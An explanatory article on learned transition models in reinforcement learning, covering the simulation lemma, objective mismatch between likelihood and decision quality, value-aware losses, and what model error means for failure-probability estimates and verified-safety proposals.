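# Transition models trained for values and decisions, and what else they can be trusted for

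## What is a learned transition model, and when is it accurate enough?

A learned transition model takes the current state of a system and an action, and estimates a probability for each possible next state. Engineers fit such models to recorded experience and then use them in place of the real system to plan, train a controller, or estimate how often a controller will fail. Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from rewards.

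The obvious way to train a transition model is to make its predictions match the transitions in the data, but some methods deliberately aim for less. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learns a model that helps it search for good moves but doesn't have to reproduce what the board or screen will look like. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), points out that rewards, tasks and search targets largely determine what this kind of model preserves. If breaking things never affected the reward, the model can do its job very well and still be wrong about how often the system breaks something.

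### States, policies and values

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking an action in a state, and transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for the next state $s'$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37.

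The value function of a policy is the expected discounted total of rewards from each starting state:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big].$$

Nobody has to add up infinitely many rewards to get it. The Bellman operator takes any guess $v$ about how much each state is worth and improves it by looking one step ahead:

$$(\mathcal{T}_{\pi}v)(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\;s'\sim P}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\big].$$

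Repeating this update from any starting guess leads to $V^{\pi}$ (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020, *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*). Someone who does not know $P$ can use a learned model $\hat P$ instead, but the updates then lead to some other function, $\hat V^{\pi}$. Most of what follows depends on the fact that the transition probabilities enter the update only through the expected value of a function at the next state.

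### A failure probability is a value function

Safety claims are usually about probabilities, such as the chance that a car leaves its lane in the next ten minutes. Such a probability can be written as an expected total of rewards. The reward is 1 in the first failure state the system enters, where the run ends, and 0 everywhere else, with no discount. The total is then 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not, so its expectation is the probability of failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) defines its safety functions in just this way.

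Most claims also have a time limit. Write $F_h(s)$ for the probability of failure within the next $h$ steps. It equals 1 in every failure state, $F_0$ equals 0 in every other state, and the rest follows by working backwards from the deadline:

$$F_h(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\;s'\sim P}\big[F_{h-1}(s')\big].$$

This is the Bellman update again, with $\gamma=1$. *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* (2022) builds on 2008 work by Abate and colleagues and gives a complementary backward recursion for the probability of staying inside a safe set. *Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar Permanently Shadowed Regions* (2023) applies this kind of recursion to a solar-powered rover that has to survive trips into the dark. Failure means leaving the operating region before reaching a safe state, and the recursion gives the lowest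 failure probability that any policy can achieve from each state.

Some methods keep the discount, which changes what the number means. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) uses a "safety critic", a learned function that estimates the discounted future probability of failure. With $\gamma=0.99$, a failure that is certain to happen at step 100 scores 0.37. This score can be read as the probability of failing before a random stop, where the chance of stopping is 1% at every step. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar random-horizon interpretation for the first arrival at safety. The safety critic's score is a legitimate quantity, but quoting it as "the probability of failure" understates late failures.

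### Scoring a model against data

Maximum likelihood is the textbook way to fit $\hat P$: choose the model that makes the observed transitions most probable, or equivalently the one with the smallest sum of $-\log\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$ over the data. With plenty of data this amounts to minimising the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth to the model,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\hat P)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\log\frac{P(s'\mid s,a)}{\hat P(s'\mid s,a)},$$

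where the average runs over the states and actions in the data. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, and infinite when the model rules out something that can really happen.

Total variation distance is easier to interpret. It is the largest disagreement between truth and model about the probability of any event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,\hat P)=\max_{A}\,\big|P(A)-\hat P(A)\big|=\tfrac12\sum_{s'}\big|P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big|.$$

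Total variation is also hard to estimate or minimise directly, so theorists bound it indirectly. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) sets out the argument. If the class of candidate models contains the true model and there is enough data, maximum likelihood makes the KL divergence small. Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, then makes the total variation small on average over the data. Extending this result to a policy that did not collect the data requires coverage, meaning that no state-action pair is much more common under the new policy than in the data.

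Jiang adds that very few deep-learning systems take this approach. Deep-learning models more often predict a single next state and penalise its distance from the observed one, for instance pixel by pixel. A small loss of this kind does not imply a small total variation, but it limits the error in value if the model's value function is smooth, meaning that nearby states have similar values. Such smoothness is plausible for a pendulum and much less so for a robot beside a cliff.

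### The simulation lemma

None of these scores takes account of what the model is for. The simulation lemma does. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to Kearns and Singh, who introduced it in 2002 to study exploration. Its exact form needs two more pieces of notation. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average of $V^{\pi}$ over the starting states and $\hat J(\pi)$ the same average of $\hat V^{\pi}$. Let $d^{\pi}$ be the policy's occupancy, the discounted share of time it spends on each state and action in the real system:

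$$d^{\pi}(s,a)=\frac{p_0(s,a)+\gamma\,p_1(s,a)+\gamma^2p_2(s,a)+\cdots}{1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots},$$

where $p_k(s,a)$ is the probability that the system is in state $s$ after $k$ steps and the policy then takes action $a$.

If the model has the rewards right, then

$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P}\hat V^{\pi}(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\hat V^{\pi}(s')\Big].$$

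The formula averages the model's one-step error in expected next-state value over the states and actions the policy actually visits, then multiplies that average by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$.

The proof takes a few lines. Both value functions satisfy their own Bellman equation. Subtract one from the other, so that the rewards cancel, and then add and subtract $\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\hat V^{\pi}(s')$:

$$\hat V^{\pi}(s)-V^{\pi}(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P}\hat V^{\pi}(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\hat V^{\pi}(s')\Big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\;s'\sim P}\Big[\hat V^{\pi}(s')-V^{\pi}(s')\Big].$$

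The first term is the one-step error at $s$. The second is the original gap, one real step later and discounted. Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly leaves a sum of one-step errors along real trajectories, with weights $\gamma,\gamma^2,\gamma^3,\ldots$. These weights add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the sum is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average one-step error over $d^{\pi}$, which completes the proof.

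The visited states come from the real system and the value function comes from the model. The lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes II* prove a version that instead uses the true value function and the states that the policy visits inside the model. The first version is easier to use for checking a model, because we can compute $\hat V^{\pi}$ and sample real transitions, but we don't know the true value function.

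So the lemma gives no weight to mistakes in states the policy never reaches, or to mistakes that move probability between next states of equal value. Suppose a delivery robot at a junction ends up in the left lane, the right lane or a ditch, and each lane carries a further 2% risk of the ditch later. Two models are right about everything except the junction.

| | Truth | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
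| Left lane | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.4995 |
| Right lane | 0.495 | 0 | 0.4995 |
| Ditch | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Total variation from truth | – | 0.495 | 0.009 |
| KL divergence from truth | – | infinite | 0.014 |
| Probability of ending in the ditch | 2.98% | 2.98% | 2.10% |

Model A does very badly on both standard scores, and under maximum likelihood a single trip in the right lane would rule it out. Yet it gets the failure probability exactly right, while Model B, which looks nearly perfect on those scores, understates it by about 30%. Grimm and colleagues would say that Model A is value equivalent to the true model for this policy and value function, meaning that it gives the same Bellman updates. But Model A is right only because the two lanes are equally dangerous. If a new policy drives faster in the right lane and raises the risk there to 10%, the true failure probability becomes 6.9%,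 but Model A still predicts 2.98%.

Some uses don't require accurate values either. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, an unreviewed preprint, extend the identity to models with wrong rewards and then subtract one policy's identity from another's. If both policies have the same constant one-step error, the errors cancel and the model ranks the pair correctly, however large the error in each value. In their test on a simulated walking robot, 45 policies had real returns between 24.0 and 171.0, while the model predicted returns between 25.4 and 136.5. The model's ranking still agreed well with the real one (a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 means the same order). Such a model can help pick the best controller, but a good ranking doesn't support a claim that the failure probability is below one in a thousand, because that requires an accurate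 estimate of the probability itself.

### Cruder bounds, and a time limit

The exact lemma contains the unknown $P$, so textbooks usually replace the bracket with its worst case. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, values lie between 0 and $V_{\max}=R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and moving a given amount of probability can change an expected value by at most that amount times $V_{\max}$. Hence

$$\big|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\big|\le\frac{\gamma\,V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P,\hat P)\big].$$

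*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves a bound of this kind in the same two steps, unrolling and then bounding by total variation. The bound can be very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $R_{\max}=1$, no value can exceed 100, but a total variation of 0.01 everywhere gives an error bound of 99, which rules out almost nothing.

Lobel and Parr explain why the usual bound is loose. Its proof adds another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, so the total soon exceeds 100%. They instead track the overlap between the real and predicted distributions of states, which shrinks by at most 1% per step and never falls below zero. For the same numbers, their bound is about 50, which is half of the possible range and still too loose to be useful for a safety claim. The bound can't be improved without further assumptions, because they construct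 an example that attains it. In their example, a state really gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model predicts a small probability at each step of moving to a state that gives no reward.

For a failure probability with a deadline of $H$ steps, the exact lemma becomes a plain sum:

$$\hat F_H(s_0)-F_H(s_0)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P}\hat F_{H-t-1}(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\hat F_{H-t-1}(s')\Big],$$

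where the outer expectation runs over the real states and actions at step $t$, and a run that has already failed adds nothing more. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) states a general lemma of this layer-by-layer type. No term can exceed the total variation at that step, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. If the total variation is at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, the failure probability is therefore off by at most $H\varepsilon$. (Lobel and Parr's version of the classic bound for general rewards grows with $H^2$, but a failure pays out only once.) Their overlap argument sharpens this to $1-(1-\varepsilon)^H$. Over 1,000 steps, a model with $\varepsilon=0.001$ could still be wrong by 63 percentage points.

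This matters for safety because some of the most ambitious proposals rely on a world model. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define "guaranteed safe AI" as an approach in which a verifier proves that an AI system meets a safety specification relative to a world model. They give the same arithmetic in a footnote: if the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, a policy proven safe for $n$ steps deserves confidence of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is 37% for the numbers above. They also say that the world model need not be complete, since the detail it needs depends on the specification. For a failure probability, the exact lemma shows that this can mean requiring the one-step errors in that probability to average out to nearly zero under the policy in question. The British research agency ARIA is funding work on the idea.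 In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for ARIA's programme, Ammann proposes specifications such as an upper bound on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for learned models that can be formally analysed. Wang and colleagues warn that a model that predicts reward can treat two histories as the same even when they differ in a fact that determines which action is safe. Even a flawless proof within such a model can guarantee little about the real system if the model is inaccurate on the property being verified.

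## Why can a model with less prediction error lead to worse decisions?

By the exact simulation lemma, a model's error in estimating a policy's value depends only on its errors in expected next-state value, in the states that the policy visits. Maximum likelihood training penalises all prediction errors in the data, whether or not they affect that value. A perfect model would have neither kind of error, but real models have limited capacity and will make some errors. Training leaves them where the loss penalises them least, which may be where a controller needs the model to be accurate.

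Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers train the model for likelihood but judge the whole system by reward. They trained 1,000 models of cart-pole, in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, and 2,400 models of half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, then compared each model's likelihood with the reward a planner earned using it. On data from expert runs, higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward, with a lot of scatter. On data spread over the whole range of states, they found no clear trend.

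They also took one good cart-pole model and searched for small changes to its last layer (about 1% of the model's parameters) that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood on held-out data. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood slightly improved. A check on held-out likelihood would therefore miss such a model, although a deliberately hostile search doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one. Ordinary training did produce a milder version of the problem. For probabilistic models trained on a grid of cart-pole states, the reward peaked at a very different point in training from the lowest validation loss, so choosing the model with the lowest loss would have given a worse controller.

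The same problem can arise between teams. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers of automated vehicles typically build the trajectory forecaster separately from the controller. The combined system can fail even if each part passes its own tests.

### One parameter, spent on the wrong state

Limited model capacity is enough to cause a mismatch between prediction error and decision quality, even with infinite data. Grimm and colleagues state in Proposition 3 that the maximum-likelihood model may not be value equivalent to the true environment, even when another model in the candidate class is.

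An example adapted from theirs has three states. The system earns a reward of 1 whenever it enters state 1, and from states 2 and 3 it always goes straight back to state 1. In state 1 the controller chooses between actions A and B. The model class has to give states 1 and 3 the same probability, so each action has only one free parameter, the probability of state 2.

| Probability of moving from state 1 to states 1, 2, 3 | Action A | Action B | Action that looks better |
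|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | A |
| Maximum-likelihood model | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | B |
| Value-equivalent model | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | A |

Maximum likelihood sets the parameter to match exactly how often action A leads to state 2. But states 2 and 3 are worth the same, so only the probability of state 1 affects the value. The value-equivalent model gets that probability right, so it gives the correct value for every policy. It also predicts that action A never leads to state 2, when in fact it does half the time, so its KL divergence from the truth is infinite, compared with 0.35 for the maximum-likelihood model. Yet a planner that uses the maximum-likelihood model will choose B and earn 0.625 per step in the long run, when it could have earned 0.667.

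In Grimm and colleagues' example, action A returns to state 1 with probability 0.6, which no model in the class can match. The closest model predicts 0.5, which still leads to choosing A, while the maximum likelihood model predicts 0.3, which leads to choosing B. So the advantage of training for values doesn't depend on the class containing an exact solution.

They found the same pattern in three small tasks. In two, they limited capacity by forcing all transitions through a small number of intermediate groups of states. Models fitted to value functions led to better policies than maximum-likelihood models, especially when the limit was tight. The third task was cart-pole with neural networks. There, the competing model minimised the squared error of a single predicted next state, so the result is weaker evidence about maximum likelihood with a full probabilistic model.

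### Moving the error while keeping its size

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a test in which they could move error from one part of the state to another. An agent in an 8×8 grid has to pick up a key, open a door in a wall and reach a goal within 60 steps. The best policy needs 11 to 13 steps. Twelve numbers describe the state, and six matter to the task: the coordinates of the agent and the key, a flag for carrying the key and a flag for the open door. The other six are a colour bit fixed for each episode, a bit that flips at every step, and the coordinates of two distractors that move at random.

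The study compares 55 models. Forty-eight use the true rules of the grid and add random noise to each predicted step, with one noise level for the relevant numbers and another for the irrelevant ones. The other seven are neural networks trained on logged transitions. A standard planner tries every sequence of four moves in the model (two for the networks) and scores the predicted end states with the exact optimal value function. It makes the first move of the best sequence, then plans again.

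Decision-relevant prediction error, or DRPE, is a weighted squared error over $H=10$ predicted steps:

$$\mathrm{DRPE}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{j}w_j\,(\hat s_{t,j}-s_{t,j})^2\Big].$$

The weights $w_j$ add up to 1 and are zero for the irrelevant numbers. Each remaining weight reflects how much the optimal value changes when only that number changes, and these weights range from 0.29 for the agent's horizontal position down to 0.10 for the door flag. Total error uses the same formula with equal weights on all twelve numbers.

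| Noise on relevant numbers (grid cells) | Noise on irrelevant numbers | Total error | DRPE | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.000 | 97% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.151 | 0.000 | 97% |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.864 | 0.000 | 97% |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.041 | 0.042 | 93% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.081 | 0.120 | 69% |
| 0.35 | 0 | 0.138 | 0.235 | 37% |
| 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.152 | 0.235 | 37% |

Two models with nearly equal total errors, 0.151 and 0.152, succeed 97% and 37% of the time. A model with a total error of 1.864 also succeeds 97% of the time, though its error is more than 13 times that of a model that usually fails. Over all 55 models, the rank correlation with success is −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for DRPE, where −1 would mean that less error always went with more success. For the 48 noisy models alone, the correlations are −0.32 and −0.98. The precise weights did not matter in a subset of 24 models, where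 equal weights on the six relevant numbers gave the same correlation as the graded ones (−0.99).

Part of this result follows from the experiment's design. The planner reads only the relevant numbers, so noise on the others can't affect it, as Wang, Fan and Huang acknowledge. The planner also rounds positions to the nearest cell, so noise of up to 0.10 cells does no harm. The experiment is useful mainly for showing how poorly total error can predict success. It provides less evidence about ordinary trained models. Among the seven neural networks, both error measures had a correlation of +0.43 with success, though it should be negative if lower error leads to better decisions.

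The second task uses the same grid but has two possible goals. The colour bit now selects the active goal, and the other becomes a hazard that ends the run. Wang, Fan and Huang compared a model with noise on the colour bit and a model with the same noise on the flipping bit. The model with the noisy colour bit has the lower total error, 0.310 against 0.333. Both models succeed 97% of the time in the first task. In the second, the model with the noisy flipping bit stays at 97%, but the one with the noisy colour bit drops to 82%, and 35 of its 240 runs end in the hazard. The paper describes this as model rankings reversing, which is a bit strong because the models were tied on the first task. The result is still a problem for safety claims, because the colour bit played no part in the first task and so no test on that task could have revealed the failure.

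### Rare events, and not knowing what matters

One network learned from 12,000 transitions produced by random moves, in which the agent hardly ever picked up the key. When the agent does pick it up, the carrying flag should change from 0 to 1. The network predicts 0.19, but the planner's simulation opens the door only if the value is above 0.5. Every plan that goes through the door therefore fails in simulation, and the agent wanders around the first room until time runs out, never succeeding. Yet the network's average squared error on the carrying flag was 0.070, slightly lower than the 0.080 of a network trained on a mix of expert and random moves, because the random data so rarely included the key being picked up. Crashes are usually rare in the data too, so a small average error is very weak evidence that a model has learned how they happen.

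Weighting the training loss towards relevant numbers reduced DRPE but led to worse decisions. With 20,000 transitions and equal weights, the networks succeeded 75% of the time. Extra weight on the relevant numbers cut DRPE from 0.076 to 0.020, and success fell to 35%. Dropping the irrelevant numbers from the loss gave the lowest DRPE, 0.011, and 4% success. The irrelevant numbers are still inputs to the next prediction, so the networks were soon predicting from states unlike any in their training data. Extra weight on pickups and door openings gave the highest success rate, 79%, but this is hard to distinguish from the 75% for equal weights, given standard errors of 7 and 3 points.

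This assumes we know which numbers are relevant. Wang, Fan and Huang tried to estimate the weights by fitting a value function to a learned model and measuring how much the function's output changed when they resampled each number. The estimate put about 40% of the weight on irrelevant numbers, and the resulting error measure predicted success no better than total error did.

Listing extra numbers as relevant, just to be safe, doesn't work either. Adding only the colour bit weakened DRPE's correlation with success from −0.98 to −0.45. Leaving out relevant numbers did no harm, but only because the artificial noise affected all six of them equally. An evaluator therefore has to include the colour bit for DRPE to reveal the danger in the second task, but doing so makes DRPE a much worse predictor of success in the first.

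### Choosing among imagined plans

Noise added to a gridworld is very different from the errors of a large network that works from camera images. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) studies models that encode images as vectors and predict how a sequence of actions will change the vector. The planner picks the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the encoded goal image.

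Such models are hard to compare because changing the model also changes which sequences the planner considers. Lu and colleagues therefore fixed 128 candidate sequences for each starting situation, ran each one in the simulator, and checked which candidate each model would select. They took released models from two families, on five simulated tasks, and continued their training with three recipes. This gave 18 configurations, each trained with three random seeds.

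Prediction error fell in all 18 configurations, by up to 30%, but the quality of the selected candidate improved by very different amounts. This improvement is measured by how much it closes the gap between the starting model's choice and the choice it would have made knowing the true outcomes. In one configuration, which pushes a block to a target position, squared error fell by 23% and the gap shrank by 57%. In another, which moves a cube, squared error also fell by 23%, but the gap shrank by only 8%, which is within the noise.

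Their explanation is that a planner only compares candidates. Let $\hat c_k$ be the predicted cost of candidate $k$ and $c_k$ its true cost. Adding a constant to every predicted cost, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the choice unchanged. The decision-relevant residual is the error that remains after the best such correction:

$$D=\inf_{a>0,\,b}\;\max_k\,\big|a\hat c_k+b-c_k\big|.$$

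If the planner selects candidate $j$ and the truly best one is $k^*$, then $c_j\le c_{k^*}+2D$. This holds because $c_j$ is at most $D$ above $a\hat c_j+b$, which is no larger than $a\hat c_{k^*}+b$ since $j$ has the lowest predicted cost, and $a\hat c_{k^*}+b$ is at most $D$ above $c_{k^*}$. A model that makes nearly the same error on every candidate will therefore choose well, though its estimates of risk may still be far off, as in Ariq and Ahmad's ranking of policies.

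Across the 18 configurations, a version of the residual based on average squared error predicted the improvement in selection with a rank correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.61 for prediction error. That's encouraging, but 18 configurations is a small sample. Lu and colleagues had preregistered a different predictor, the share of candidate pairs that the model puts in the right order. Its rank correlation was 0.73.

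Near-ties are the difficult cases. A planner that takes the lowest predicted cost among many similar candidates tends to pick the one with the most optimistic error. If $L$ candidates are nearly tied and their errors are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected optimism grows like $\sigma\sqrt{2\log L}$, so considering more candidates also gives the planner more errors to exploit. The remedy that Lu and colleagues propose, decision-aligned selection, uses several separately trained copies of the model. It rescales each copy's costs to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and calls the result $s_m(k)$ for copy $m$. The planner then chooses the candidate with the lowest

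$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}s_m(k)+\beta\,\operatorname{std}_m s_m(k),$$

with $M=3$ copies and a penalty $\beta=1$ on disagreement. Averaging reduces the errors that the copies don't share. This rule selected better candidates than a single copy in 12 of 18 configurations, and better ones than a single model trained three times as long in 14 of 18.

Averaging several copies of the model brought modest gains when the planner controlled the system. On block-pushing, success rose from 89.6% with one copy to 92.0% with several, while one copy with three times as many candidates reached 89.3%. Across nine preregistered comparisons, the average gain was half a percentage point. Copies trained the same way share most of their error, and averaging can't remove the shared part.

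### The case for maximum likelihood

Control engineers fitted models by prediction accuracy long before anyone worried about objective mismatch. Lambert and colleagues point out that classical system identification assumes practically unlimited data from the whole range of states and actions. Reinforcement learning is meant to work with little data, most of it collected while pursuing a single goal.

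When the class of models contains the truth and the data are plentiful and cover the policy in question, Jiang's argument shows that maximum likelihood makes the total variation small over the states and actions that matter. This result doesn't depend on any reward or value function, so the same model will do for a new reward or a new definition of failure, as long as the data also cover the new policy. No model fitted to a particular value function has a guarantee this broad. In the three-state example, a second free parameter per action would be enough for maximum likelihood to recover the truth.

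Jiang also suggests that theorists and practitioners disagree about learned models partly because they have different training methods in mind. Learned models have a reputation for errors that compound over long predictions. In theory, the error grows only linearly with the horizon, which is about as good as any method that learns from single transitions can do. Jiang's explanation is that the one-step error is already the wrong kind. A model trained on squared error must predict a single next state $\hat f(s,a)$. At the junction in the earlier example, the best such prediction is a spot between the two equally likely lanes, where the robot almost never is. Talvitie (2017), which Jiang cites, showed that models trained on raw pixels readily produce screens that the real system could never show.

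In a deterministic world, where the true next state is $f(s,a)$, the smoothness condition takes a simple form. If the model's value function changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then

$$\big|\hat V^{\pi}(\hat f(s,a))-\hat V^{\pi}(f(s,a))\big|\le L\,\big\|\hat f(s,a)-f(s,a)\big\|.$$

This works very well in the standard linear control problem, where the noise is Gaussian, so minimising squared error is the same as maximum likelihood, and the value functions are quadratic. It works badly for the robot beside the cliff. If the robot's probability of falling rises from 0 to 1 over the last centimetre before the edge, then $L$ is 100 per metre, and a position error of only 5 millimetres can change the predicted probability of falling by 50 percentage points.

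Some of the evidence against accurate models is therefore evidence against squared error. In Lambert and colleagues' cart-pole tests, the networks that made single predictions never reached full performance, while the probabilistic networks trained on likelihood did better until they began to overfit. The gridworld network that never learned to pick up the key failed mainly because it had too little data, but its single predictions also contributed. If the planner could have treated 0.19 as a probability, the door would have opened in about one in five imagined runs.

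This doesn't explain everything. The hostile search on cart-pole started from a probabilistic model, and the three-state example uses exact maximum likelihood with unlimited data. Wei and colleagues add that a complex environment may exceed a model's capacity however much data there is. The guarantee is also very demanding. They quote a 2020 bound by Xu and colleagues,

$$\big|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\big|\le\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\big(\sqrt{\epsilon_M}+2\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}\big),$$

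where $\epsilon_M$ is the model's average KL divergence over the data and $\epsilon_\pi$ limits how far the new policy departs from the behaviour policy, the one that collected the data. With the earlier numbers, $\gamma=0.99$ and $R_{\max}=1$, guaranteeing an error below 1 on a scale of 0 to 100 would require a KL divergence under about 0.000000005, even if the policy doesn't change at all. A model can do far better than this worst case, but the bound can't tell an engineer whether a particular model does. When a model can't get close to the truth everywhere, somebody has to decide which errors to accept, and value-aware losses make that decision according to the effect of each error on value.

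## How is a model trained to be accurate for values?

The exact simulation lemma suggests training a model to keep its errors in expected next-state value small, and ignoring all its other errors. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this under the name value-aware model learning (VAML). They called maximum likelihood "an overkill", because it takes no account of the decision problem or of the algorithm that will solve it. For a single value function $V$, the value-aware loss at a state and action is

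$$\ell_V(s,a)=\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}V(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P}V(s')\Big)^2.$$

If this is zero everywhere, a Bellman update of $V$ gives the same result in the model as in the real system.

Unfortunately we don't know $V$ before planning, and planning needs the model. VAML gets round this by preparing for the worst. It takes a class $\mathcal F$ of functions that the planner might produce and minimises

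$$L_{\mathcal F}(\hat P)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\nu}\Big[\sup_{V\in\mathcal F}\ell_V(s,a)\Big],$$

where $\nu$ is usually the distribution of the data. In practice the value of the observed next state stands in for the expectation under $P$.

Finding the worst function is hard when $\mathcal F$ is a set of neural networks, but easy when $\mathcal F$ is linear, meaning that every $V$ in it is a weighted sum of $d$ features of the state, $V(s')=w\cdot\phi(s')$, with $\|w\|\le B$. The largest gap is then $B\,\|\mathbb{E}_{P}\phi-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\phi\|$, so at each state and action the model only has to get the averages of the $d$ features right. Farahmand and colleagues tested VAML on one small problem with a coarse class of models. According to Wei and colleagues, VAML gave smaller value errors and more reward than maximum likelihood.

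### Widening the class of functions

Maximum likelihood does keep the value-aware loss under control, if loosely. Suppose all values lie between 0 and $V_{\max}$, and let $A$ be the set of next states to which $P$ gives more probability than $\hat P$. The function with the largest gap equals $V_{\max}$ on $A$ and 0 elsewhere, and its gap is

$$V_{\max}\big(P(A)-\hat P(A)\big)=V_{\max}\,\mathrm{TV}(P,\hat P)\le V_{\max}\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\hat P)/2}.$$

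No other function in this range can give a larger error, so a small KL divergence guarantees a small value-aware loss. The converse is false, because if $\mathcal F$ contains only constant functions, every model has zero value-aware loss, however far it is from the true dynamics.

At the other extreme, $\mathcal F$ contains every function between 0 and $V_{\max}$. The same calculation then gives a worst gap of $V_{\max}\,\mathrm{TV}$, so VAML again has to learn the whole distribution.

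A natural compromise is to allow only smooth functions. A function is Lipschitz with constant $C$ if its value changes by at most $C$ per unit of distance. Asadi, Cater and colleagues (2018), in *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that for the class of all such functions

$$\sup_{V\in\mathcal F}\ell_V(s,a)=\big(C\,W(P,\hat P)\big)^2,$$

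where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The proof rests on a standard duality theorem: $W$ is also the largest gap in expected value over all functions with Lipschitz constant 1. Multiplying those functions by $C$ multiplies the gap by $C$.

They also give a condition under which value functions belong to this class. Let $K_R$ be the Lipschitz constant of the reward. Let $K_T$ measure how quickly two nearby states move apart: it is the largest Wasserstein distance between their next-state distributions, per unit of distance between the states. A Bellman update turns a function with constant $K$ into one with constant at most $K_R+\gamma K_T K$. Repeating the update adds up a geometric series, so

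$$C=\frac{K_R}{1-\gamma K_T}\qquad\text{if }\gamma K_T<1.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, nearby states can move apart by at most about 1% per step. The reward for a failure probability jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the failure region, so in a continuous state space $K_R$ is infinite and the theorem gives no usable $C$. Noise in the real system may still make the failure probability smooth.

The Wasserstein distance is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the equality means that preparing for every smooth function again requires matching the whole distribution, which VAML was meant to avoid. The delivery robot at the junction illustrates the problem. Suppose the right lane is 3 metres from the left one and the ditch is 3 metres beyond that. The robot's current failure probability is 0.02 in each lane and 1 in the ditch, so it changes by at most 0.33 per metre. Model A predicts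 the left lane whenever the robot stays on the road, while Model B predicts the lane probabilities almost correctly but understates the probability of the ditch.

| Functions in the class | Largest gap, Model A | Largest gap, Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The current failure probability only | 0 | 0.009 |
| All functions changing by at most 0.33 per metre | 0.485 | 0.013 |
| All functions between 0 and 1 | 0.495 | 0.009 |

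Model A is perfect when the class contains only one function. If the class is expanded to all equally smooth functions, Model A's largest gap is 37 times Model B's, even though the robot and the models are unchanged. This is because the larger class includes functions that make one lane almost as bad as the ditch.

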